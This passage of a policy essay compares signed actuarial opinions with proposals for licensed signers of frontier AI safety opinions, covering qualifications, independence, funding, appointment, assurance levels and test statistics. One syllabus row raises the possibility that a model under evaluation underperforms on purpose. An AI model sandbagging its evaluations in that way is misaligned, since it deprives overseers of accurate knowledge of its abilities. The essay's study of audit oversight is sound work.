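| BABL AI's auditor certificate | An individual | The content of its own courses, which include risk assessment and testing for bias |
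| ForHumanity's auditor certificate | An individual | Knowledge of its own audit criteria |
| Accreditation using ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification body | Whether the body has the competent staff and procedures to audit AI management systems |

None of these requires a candidate to judge whether the evidence in a frontier safety case supports its conclusion. The ISO route is also limited by the standard itself. An auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed complained that a company could meet some of the criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". A certification body could be fully competent to apply that standard and still be unable to tell whether a model was dangerous.

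ISACA's approach of adding AI to an existing audit qualification has some merit, because an experienced auditor already knows how to test evidence and deal with an unhelpful client. But someone who signs opinions on frontier AI systems needs much more technical knowledge than an add-on can provide.

### How many people could do the work

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff. Britain's wider AI assurance industry employs about 12,500 people by the UK government's estimate, but few of them do this kind of work.

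Suppose, as a rough estimate, that a signature requirement meant eight developers each needed four opinions a year, and that each opinion took a signer and eight specialists six weeks. The 32 opinions would take 1,728 person-weeks, or about 38 people working 45 weeks a year, which looks manageable if the work is spread evenly. If half the releases fell within the same eight weeks, however, the work would occupy 108 people at once, more than METR and Apollo employed between them. Many of the few hundred people who could do this work also work for governments, specialise in a single risk or have ties to a developer that would rule them out.

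Far fewer people would need to be licensed to sign. Even in those busy eight weeks, 12 signers could handle the 16 opinions if they worked on one after another, and a few dozen would give developers and regulators some choice. But an exam for such a small group would probably attract fewer than 50 new candidates a year, the level at which NCEES starts to question whether an exam is worth running. The exam would need a subsidy, or it would have to be a specialist paper on top of a broader qualification in AI auditing. The second option is another argument for the tiers that Brundage and colleagues propose.

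They also suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. This could enlarge the pool of specialists fairly quickly. Turning academics into signers would take longer, because signers also need experience with companies and with giving clients unwelcome news.

### Registering auditors before standards exist

Critics can object that a register set up before anyone has agreed on standards will mainly help weak auditors, because it gives them an official listing to show clients, whereas strong auditors already have a reputation. California's disclaimer that registration is not an endorsement may not help much, because people readily assume somebody has checked. In a British poll cited by Groves and colleagues, 53 per cent wrongly believed AI tools had to be certified before going on sale.

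The reply is that audits will take place anyway, because of the White House accord and the Illinois law. With a register, regulators at least know who is doing the work, and they can use the reports and complaints they collect to write better standards. Actuaries signed opinions for more than a decade before they had a standards board. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed considered New York's bias audits a poor measure of risk but a useful start. Others feared that auditing would become an empty ritual and that the profession would lose its credibility before it was established.

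The actuarial precedent is weaker than it looks, because casualty actuaries had taken examinations for decades before regulators asked for their opinions. AI auditors would start with neither exams nor standards. The reply justifies a register of each auditor's experience, methods and past reports, which clients could use to compare auditors, but it doesn't justify letting only registered auditors sign safety opinions. That restriction would protect weak auditors from competition and make them seem more credible.

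### An illustrative syllabus

The table sketches what a licensed signer might have to show. It is an illustration, and no regulator or professional body has adopted it.

| Subject | What the candidate would have to do |
|---|---|
| Safety arguments | Find the gaps in a written case, such as test results from an older version of the model |
| Testing and statistics | Work out how much a result can support; after 300 independent trials without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be about 1 per cent |
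| Model behaviour | Judge whether the testers drew out the model's full abilities, and whether it might have underperformed on purpose |
| Misuse and security | Recognise when the case needs a biologist or a security expert, and explain how that person's findings affect it |
| Organisations | Interview staff and establish who had the power to stop a release |
| Law and ethics | Identify a conflict of interest, and decide when to refuse to sign |

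Candidates could take a written paper on these subjects and then a two-day practical exam. In the practical, they would review an invented safety case in which the examiners had planted ten errors, gaining marks for each error they found and losing marks for false alarms. This would test judgement better than multiple-choice questions do, and the examiners could still defend their marking because they would know where the errors were. They could also write a new case every few months instead of waiting three years.

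The rule might require three years of experience assessing AI systems, including at least five completed assessments at two or more developers. A licensed signer would have to supervise two of the five. There would be no licensed signers at first, so the regulator could grant the first group two-year licences based on their past work and the practical exam. It would then close that route, as Texas did for software engineers, though preferably with a suitable exam already in place.

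Signers would also need to keep up to date. Thirty hours of courses a year may be enough for an actuary whose methods change slowly. For frontier AI, it would be safer to make signers retake the practical exam every two years, with a case based on the newest kinds of system.

### One signer or a team

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed generally doubted that anyone would have deep expertise in all three areas of competence. They preferred a team of specialists to a single generalist.

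But if each specialist signs only for their own part, nobody answers for how the parts fit together. Suppose a biologist finds that a model can help make a pathogen only when its safeguards are off. A tester finds that the safeguards hold against ordinary users, and a security expert finds that a skilled thief could copy the model. The findings don't contradict each other, and each specialist might sign without hesitation. Yet a thief who copied the model could switch off its safeguards and get its help making a pathogen. Somebody has to read all three findings together and notice this.

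A case that depends on several findings is usually less certain than each finding is on its own. If it depends on three separate findings, and each specialist is 95 per cent sure of theirs, the chance that all three are right is about 86 per cent, assuming their errors are independent. With five findings it falls to 77 per cent. A lead signer who repeated the specialists' 95 per cent would overstate how likely the whole case is to be right.

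The best arrangement is probably a licensed lead who signs for the whole opinion, with named specialists who each sign for their own part. Actuaries already do something close to this when they name a colleague whose analysis they relied on. The lead need not be able to repeat a biologist's experiments, but should be able to say what result would have changed the biologist's conclusion, and to ask for more work if the biologist's reasoning is unconvincing. A specialist who disagrees with the lead should have the right to record the disagreement in the opinion itself, because the lead could otherwise leave out an objection from someone who may be the only person who understood the problem.

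## Appointing and paying the signer

An American insurer's board appoints the actuary who judges its reserves, and the insurer pays for the opinion. In many companies the actuary is also an employee whose managers decide their pay and promotion. AI developers have similar power over outside assessors, because they choose the assessors, often pay them, and decide whether to give them access again.

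### How regulators protect the actuary

The NAIC's instructions give the actuary some protection. They require the actuary to report to the board every year, so managers can't easily keep an unwelcome estimate from the directors. The insurer must also tell its home state's regulator within five business days if the board replaces the actuary who signed the last opinion. It then has ten business days to send a letter saying whether it disagreed with that actuary in the previous 24 months about the content of the opinion, such as its scope, its wording, the quality of the data or the risk of material adverse deviation. The letter must include disagreements that the two sides settled. The insurer must also ask the former actuary to confirm or dispute this account in writing, and pass the reply to the regulator.

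Suppose the insurer in the earlier example planned to hold a reserve of 80, and its actuary objected because the lowest reasonable amount was 85.1. The insurer then raised the reserve to 86, got a clean opinion, and hired a different actuary the next year. Readers would see nothing unusual in the two opinions, but the regulator would learn about the disagreement.

These rules do less about pressure that doesn't lead to a dismissal. If an employee lowers an estimate to please a manager and keeps the job, no letter goes to the regulator. The duty to report disagreements also covers only the actuary who signed the last filed opinion. A company can therefore consult several actuaries before appointing one, and the regulator may never hear about the others. If three competent actuaries estimate the required reserve at 90, 94.5 and 99, and each accepts any reserve within 10 per cent of their own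 estimate, a reserve of 82 is reasonable according to the first and deficient according to the other two. The company can get a favourable opinion by hiring the first, without any of the three doing anything wrong.

Canada's Insurance Companies Act requires a newly chosen actuary, before accepting the post, to ask the predecessor for a written explanation of why they left. It also bars an insurer's chief executive from being its appointed actuary. Britain allowed this in the 1990s, and its oldest life insurer gave both jobs to the same man.

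### Equitable Life

Equitable Life, founded in 1762, belonged to its policyholders. From 1957 to 1988 it sold pension policies that guaranteed a minimum annuity rate, the rate at which customers could turn their savings into a yearly income at retirement. For decades the guarantee cost almost nothing, because market rates were higher. Then interest rates fell and people began to live longer, and from 1993 the guaranteed rates were often higher than the market's.

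Equitable responded by paying a smaller final bonus to customers who used the guarantee. Suppose a customer had savings of £100,000, of which £30,000 was the final bonus. At a market rate of 7 per cent, this would buy an income of £7,000 a year. At a guaranteed rate of 10 per cent, it should have bought £10,000. But Equitable would withhold the £30,000 and apply the 10 per cent to the remaining £70,000, which also gave £7,000, so the guarantee was worth nothing to the customer.

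In July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that Equitable could not do this. The ruling cost the society about £1.5 billion, and it had very little spare capital because its policy was to distribute all its profits to members. It failed to find a buyer and stopped selling new policies that December. The following July it cut the value of pension policies that shared in its profits by 16 per cent.

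Roy Ranson became Equitable's appointed actuary in 1982. In 1991 he also became chief executive, and he kept both jobs until he retired in 1997. As appointed actuary, he had to advise the directors on whether the society could afford its bonuses and how much it should reserve for its guarantees. As chief executive, he was responsible for growth, and high bonuses attracted customers. If he had thought as actuary that the bonuses were too generous, he would have had to challenge his own strategy as chief executive.

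The Treasury commissioned an inquiry from Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge. His *Report of the Equitable Life Inquiry* (2004) concluded that the society was mainly "the author of its own misfortunes". For much of the 1990s, the policy values it quoted to policyholders added up to more than its assets. The non-executive directors lacked the actuarial knowledge to challenge Ranson, and relied on him and his staff for advice. The government's regulators also relied on the appointed actuary, and they had let him take both jobs. In 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments, found that letting him hold both was maladministration.

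Separating the jobs after Ranson retired did not solve the problem. The society then relied on a reinsurance contract to report much smaller reserves for the guarantees, and the regulator did not know about a side letter that weakened the cover.

Britain abolished the appointed actuary for life insurers at the end of 2004, a change its financial regulator had been planning before Penrose reported. The board became responsible for the reserves. One actuary advised the board on them, and another, the with-profits actuary, advised on the fair treatment of customers whose policies shared in the profits. Neither could be the chief executive, and the with-profits actuary could not sit on the board. The company's auditor also had to take advice from an actuary independent of the company. A few months later the *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) found the profession too inward-looking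 and subject to too little outside scrutiny. It recommended that the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants, oversee actuaries as well.

The British reform assigned advising, deciding and checking to different people, and an outside signer for AI would be a checker. But Equitable's directors also depended on an expert whose work they could not judge, and a developer's board could easily be in the same position. At least one director would need to know enough to question the signer, preferably without executives present.

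### Do outside actuaries do better?

Equitable was an extreme case, and few actuaries run the companies whose reserves they assess. Insurers more often choose between an employee and a consultant. Among the thirty American insurers with the largest shortfalls in 2002, employees had warned of a material shortfall slightly more often than consultants. If employment made no difference, a gap at least this large in the employees' favour would appear by chance about 47 per cent of the time, so the figures can't show which group is franker.

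Better-known statistical studies compare types of firm instead. They can measure errors in reserves because insurers later publish revised figures for the same claims. Petroni and Beasley (1996), in *Errors in Accounting Estimates and Their Relation to Audit Firm Type*, compared American property and casualty insurers audited by the eight largest accounting firms with those audited by smaller firms, and found no overall difference in the accuracy or bias of the reserves.

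Financially weak insurers have the strongest motive to report low reserves, and they tend to do so. In *The Association between External Monitoring and Earnings Management in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, Gaver and Paterson (2001) found that this tendency essentially disappeared when both the auditor and the actuary came from the six largest accounting firms. That is a large effect, but selection may explain part of it, because insurers choose these firms. A weak insurer that means to report honestly may be more willing to hire a large firm, and a large firm may turn away the riskiest insurers.

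The same researchers found in 2007 that weak insurers under-reserved less when they were important clients of the local office that audited them. An auditor has more to gain from pleasing an important client, but also more to lose if that client fails after a clean report. The incentive to avoid that loss would be weaker in AI, where a wrong opinion about a rare catastrophe will probably never be discovered.

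### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one.

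The new system had four features:

- the plant no longer chose its auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

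Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Their operators probably expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show how much each contributed. Changing only who pays the auditor might achieve far less.

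Some of this would also work for frontier AI. A central pool could pay signers a flat fee, and a second team could rerun some of the tests in a safety case to see whether the scores match. The signer's judgement is harder to check this way, since two honest signers may disagree about what a score means. Still, a regulator could commission a second full opinion on one case in five, which would mean six or seven a year if there are 32 opinions, as assumed earlier.

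Random assignment would work less well with so few companies. If four firms shared eight developers, a developer would have a one in four chance of getting the same firm next time. Each firm would expect to meet every developer again before long, so it might want to stay on good terms with them. The regulator would also lose a way of spotting dishonesty. In Gujarat, hundreds of readings just below the limit made the dishonesty obvious, but eight safety cases about eight different systems would show no such pattern.

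### Boeing's authorised representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new aircraft itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. At Boeing these employees, known as authorised representatives, were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and they answered to Boeing managers who handled most of the contact with it.

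Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee obtained the results of a survey that Boeing had conducted in 2016. Of the authorised representatives who responded, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

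These are perceptions at one company, and they don't prove that pressure caused the crashes. The committee also reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and considered the result catastrophic. It said four authorised representatives knew about this and none told the FAA.

In December 2020 Congress prohibited aircraft manufacturers from interfering with employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, and gave the FAA more control over who may do it. The manufacturers still pay these employees.

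There was a good reason for using Boeing's own engineers, who knew the aircraft far better than most outsiders could. A developer's safety staff have the same advantage with its AI systems. They could reasonably sign for individual test results or records in a safety case if someone outside the company signs the overall opinion and can talk to them without a manager present.

### Shares, fees and future access

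Developers expanded outside assessment in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. The company was also using SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

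Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also had a commercial partnership, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture is so large that losing the evaluation fee would hardly matter, but it has other business with Anthropic to protect.

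#### Shares

Many of the people best qualified to judge frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Under PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, an American standard for auditors of public companies, an auditor's independence is impaired if the auditor has, or has committed to acquire, any direct or material indirect financial interest in the client. Anthropic likewise holds that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the companies they evaluate.

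A signer who owns shares in the developer could lose a large amount of money by signing an adverse opinion. For example, if the signer holds $2 million of shares and the opinion would delay a release and reduce the shares' value by 5 per cent, the signer would lose $100,000 by signing it.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit. Other members of the team could hold shares if they disclosed them, because excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts. Many frontier developers are private companies, so a former employee who holds shares may have to wait for a chance to sell them. That person could still advise on a narrow technical question while someone else signs.

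#### Fees

Professional rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these limits would suit frontier AI, because there are so few clients. Simple arithmetic supports their doubt. If all its clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent of its fees, and at least eleven to keep each below 10 per cent. With eight developers, even a firm that audited all of them would get 12.5 per cent of its fees from each, which meets the 15 per cent limit but not the 10 per cent one. If four firms shared the work equally, each would have two clients and get half its fees from each.

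A firm could reduce these shares by taking on other work, such as auditing hospitals' AI systems. But if it consults for the same developers, its overall dependence on them will grow. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. A fee limit would identify these firms but wouldn't give them another source of income.

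#### Access

An assessor who takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to do the work. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to future models depends on good relations with the developer, which gives assessors a reason to avoid findings that might end the relationship. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a similar problem for outside researchers, who risk losing access or facing legal threats if they probe a model.

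Losing access to a developer's models would harm an AI assessor more than losing a client normally harms an actuary. An actuary can work for hundreds of other insurers, but an organisation founded to study frontier models has only a handful of companies to study, and falling behind on the newest models would damage its reputation and its research. Even a non-profit that refuses all payment from developers is therefore not fully independent of them. The remedy is to give whoever holds the appointment a legal right of access, so that the developer can't withdraw access in response to a bad report.

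#### Movement of staff

People also move between developers and assessors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, for their close ties to the industry and its philanthropic funders. One example is Guidelight, whose chief executive previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Former employees often know where to look for problems, and a past job doesn't make their judgement unreliable. The hope of a future job is more worrying than a past one, because the developer can reward a favourable opinion after the signer has given it.

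*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses two standard remedies. One is rotation, where a different evaluator takes over before the first becomes too close to the company's staff. The other is a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a developer they assessed or one of its competitors. With rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and restrictions on later jobs make it harder to recruit evaluators.

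Conflict rules also increase the number of signers needed. The earlier estimate was that 12 signers could handle a busy release season. If ties ruled out a third of all licensed signers, the profession would need 18 to have 12 available. It would need even more if each signer had conflicts with different developers and the signers all had to find suitable cases at once.

### The AEF-1 standard and California's rule

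The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, several of whom helped to write it, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed that September, adds that developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them.

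*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in AEF-1. The standard's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator owned by a competitor of the developer must disclose this, but the standard does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling the evaluator. The rules on family and friends are weak, and donors to an evaluator may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot stop a developer from using future access as leverage.

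The omission of pending job offers is the most serious of these gaps for a signer, and one of the easiest to close. A rule could require signers to report any approach about a job and step aside if they want to pursue it. The problem of future access is harder to fix, because a voluntary standard binds the evaluators who adopt it and cannot force a developer to invite them back.

Much of AEF-1 relies on disclosure, which helps most when the reader can do something about a conflict of interest. A developer that learns its assessor has a conflict can hire a different one, but members of the public can only trust the report less, and they may not know how much less.

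The independence rules in California's AB 1405 became narrower as the bill moved through the legislature. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law instead forbids auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. It also bars them from audits where a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

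The general test can cover shares and business deals that the 12-month bars did not mention, but an auditor can now ask the company for a job as soon as the audit ends. An auditor who plans to do that has a reason to be lenient throughout the audit, even if they never discuss it with the company. The old rule would have weakened that incentive by delaying the job for at least a year.

A one-year bar might be excessive if it covered every biologist or programmer who contributes to an audit, given how few specialists there are. Applying it only to the signer would be much less of a burden, because only a few dozen people would have to accept it in return for a licence. A regulator could pay them a retainer if the restriction deterred too many candidates.

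### Who should pay

The table compares the main sources of money.

| Payer | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | Simple; the company that creates the risk bears the cost | The signer may soften findings to win repeat work |
| The developer's insurer | The insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk | It has little reason to care about losses above the policy limit |
| A levy on all developers, through a central pool | No single developer controls the signer's fee | It needs a law and an honest administrator; developers may lobby to keep it low |
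| The government, from taxes | No financial tie to developers | Budget cuts, political pressure and limits on salaries |
| Charitable donors | Quick to arrange; no fee from the developer | Donations can stop, and donors may own shares in AI companies |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, because they have more to gain from an accurate assessment than from a satisfied client. The researchers don't recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

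Insurers would be well suited to pay for opinions on ordinary harms, such as data leaks and faulty advice, where claims are frequent enough to show whether the signer was right. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion loses the same amount whether a catastrophe does $1 billion or $50 billion in damage, so it has little financial reason to pay a signer to investigate the risk of damage above $1 billion. It could also exclude catastrophes altogether.

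Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for a levy in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They compare AI evaluation with the rating of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings and could try another agency if one did not give them the top rating. They propose that the law make AI companies pay into a pool in advance, and that an independently governed administrator choose the evaluators and pay them. The writers work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from guaranteed funding, but the danger they describe is well established.

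They draw on several existing arrangements. American public companies must pay fees to support the PCAOB, the body that oversees their auditors, or face legal action. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the government's review of their products. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts, shows the weakness of a voluntary fund. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years, but the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

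Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a levy. The 32 opinions a year estimated earlier would take 1,728 person-weeks of work. At an assumed $10,000 a week, that comes to about $17.3 million, or $2.2 million for each of eight developers. This is about 0.4 per cent of revenue for a developer at the Illinois law's revenue threshold of $500 million. Second opinions, computing time and administration would add to the total. A levy based on revenue would shift more of the cost to the largest companies.

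The pool also needs a rule on what it pays for. Kalkar and colleagues would pay evaluators for reaching agreed stages of the work, such as delivering the evidence, and would never pay more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. In Gujarat, auditors earned more for accuracy, which worked because an engineer could check their readings by measuring the same chimney again. A pool could reward accurate test results too, but it couldn't sensibly reward accurate judgements about catastrophe, because nobody could tell whose judgement was accurate.

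### Who should choose and dismiss the signer

Changing who pays the signer achieves little if the developer still picks the signer. A signer who hopes to be appointed again has much the same incentive to please the developer whether the developer or a pooled fund pays the fee.

| Who chooses | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, freely | Quick; the developer can find someone who knows its systems | It can shop for a lenient signer |
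| The developer, from an approved list | Keeps out people with no competence or obvious conflicts | It can still choose the most lenient person on the list |
| The insurer | It wants to know the risk it is taking on | It may prefer a cheap or narrow opinion |
| An administrator, at random | Nobody can reward a signer with the next appointment | The signer may lack the right expertise |
| An administrator, by matching expertise | A better fit for the case | The administrator could have favourites or come under pressure |
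| The regulator | Publicly accountable | A regulator under political pressure could pick someone to suit the result it wants |

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, uses more than one of these methods when it requires an outside "skilled person" to review a firm. Either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. This lets the regulator choose the reviewer in the cases that worry it most.

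For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose that a committee assign the work. Its members would serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules. Evaluators would submit plans, and the committee would compare prices only among those with adequate skills and security. If several were suitable, it could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked a necessary qualification, but could not choose the replacement.

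Developers can have legitimate reasons to object to a signer. A signer who has just spent six weeks inside a rival company may know its secrets and might pass something on without meaning to. But an unlimited right to object would let a developer choose its own signer. If there were four suitable signers, for example, the developer could reject three without giving reasons and get the one it wanted.

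The strongest arrangement on this evidence is a compulsory levy, with an administrator who matches signers to cases by expertise and chooses at random when more than one is suitable. This keeps the two features of the Gujarat system that did most to make auditors independent of the plants they audited, while allowing for differences in expertise among those who sign opinions on AI systems. It would need legislation. Illinois and the White House accord both let developers hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, but in early December developers were still choosing their own assessors.

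Until such a law exists, AI regulators could borrow the actuarial rules on dismissal and close the gap in them. A developer would have to notify the regulator when it first engaged a signer, so that it could not quietly drop one who seemed likely to object. If it replaced the signer, before or after the opinion, it and the signer would both have to explain why in writing. The developer would also have to name anyone else it had asked for a preliminary view. It could still consult three signers and hire the most favourable, but the regulator would know about the other two and could ask for their views.

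## Forming and wording an opinion on AI safety

The law sets the question an appointed actuary must answer, which is whether the insurer's reserves are reasonable. A professional signing an opinion on AI safety would first have to define the question, because developers' safety claims are often too broad to check and the system may change before the signer finishes.

Suppose a developer plans to release version 4.2 of an AI agent that does office tasks on customers' computers. Each customer sets the agent's permissions, such as which files it may open and whether it may send email. In its safety case, the developer claims that the agent exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000. The developer expects customers to give the agent 10 million tasks in the first year.

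### Fixing the claim and the version

A signer could not test a claim that the agent "respects permissions" unless the claim includes a failure rate and a definition of failure. The definition should make clear, for instance, whether opening a forbidden file and closing it at once counts as a failure. The claim also has to specify whether the rate covers only ordinary customers or also people who try to trick the agent. And "version 4.2" has to mean one trained model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards, since changing any of them could change the rate.

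Outside reviewers already specify some of these points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) names the two models concerned and notes that Anthropic extended its claim to future models within a specified scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents that four companies use internally, covers a stated four-week period. A signer would need both the list of models and the dates, because a company can change a model's safeguards without renaming the model.

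### Choosing the evidence

The signer should list the evidence the claim needs before looking at what the developer has collected. A signer who starts with the developer's evidence can easily overlook a missing test. For the agent, the list might look like this.

| Question | Evidence | Can the signer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent exceed its permissions? | Results from at least 3,000 varied tasks | Yes, by running new tasks |
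| Will customers get the version that the signer tested? | A fingerprint of the model file, meaning a short code that changes if the file does | Yes, with enough access |
| Does the agent behave the same way outside tests? | Records from a limited release and from the developer's own monitoring | Partly |
| Did the developer leave out bad results? | A complete log of test runs, and interviews with staff | Partly, since a determined company could hide some |
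| Who can change the safeguards after release? | Internal rules and records of past changes | Partly |

The developer has to supply some of the answers. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. An actuary can at least check an insurer's figures against its filed accounts, but someone signing an opinion on an AI system will often have no second set of records to check the developer's answers against.

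Honest answers can also be wrong. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content. A signer who asked about the classifiers during those months could have received a sincere but mistaken answer. The signer should therefore test, where possible, any statement that would change the conclusion if false, and list in the opinion the statements they could not test.

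A signer without access to the model file can still look for signs that the company has switched models. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight sets of safety questions. Their method estimates the properties of each question and each model, and they showed that it can detect when a company has changed the model behind an online service.

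### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Access and scope | What readers can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines a particular system | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is right | The best existing practice, and the recommended starting point |
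| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | More confidence, including about risks that arise from how the company works | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | High confidence about the company as a whole | Not yet feasible |
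| AAL-4 | Enough to uncover any serious attempt to mislead the auditor | The company has not deceived the auditor on anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

The top two levels were not achievable for technical and organisational reasons. An auditor can confirm that a company's records agree with each other, but ruling out deception means showing that no other records exist. For a frontier developer, that could require an account of everything its computers did during training. The auditor would have to get this account without taking away trade secrets, and keep it up to date as the systems changed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI tools might summarise material too sensitive to share directly. They recommend that funders pay for research on such methods and that leading developers try them with auditors.

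AAL-1 might be enough for the office agent because the signer can run the tasks and see the results, and the developer has little opportunity to fake them. A claim that nobody inside the company could secretly use a more dangerous model would need a much higher level.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants have an older distinction, based on how much work the auditor has done. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, provides for reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states a positive conclusion that, in the auditor's opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects. This level of assurance is high but not absolute.

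For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often asking questions and looking for anything odd instead of testing in detail. The auditor then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. A company's annual audit gives reasonable assurance, and a review of its half-year figures usually gives limited assurance.

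If the signer ran 3,000 tasks on the agent, they could give a positive conclusion about its failure rate. If they only read the developer's test report and interviewed its engineers, they could honestly write that no problem had come to their attention. Many customers would take both statements to mean that the agent is safe. The negative form is also awkward because a signer who looks less hard notices fewer problems. This form may be tolerable for half-year accounts, because a full audit follows within months, but a developer could release an AI system and replace it without anyone ever examining it more fully.

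### What clean test results can support

Suppose the signer runs 3,000 tasks and the agent never exceeds its permissions. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The signer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when no task fails, the upper limit on the failure rate at this confidence level is 3 divided by the number of tasks.

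That just supports the developer's claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. But a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures over 10 million tasks. There may be far fewer, or none, but the test cannot rule out a number close to 10,000.

If the developer had claimed a failure rate below one in a million, the signer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. A hundred computers running one task a minute could finish them in three weeks. But if a person had to spend ten minutes checking each result, the checking would take about 280 working years. The signer would have to rely on software for most of it, and would need to know how often the software missed a failure.

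One failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent, which is too high to support the claim. To support it despite one failure, the signer would need about 4,750 trials. The signer should also fix the number of trials in advance, because a developer who keeps adding trials until the figure looks good will end up with false confidence.

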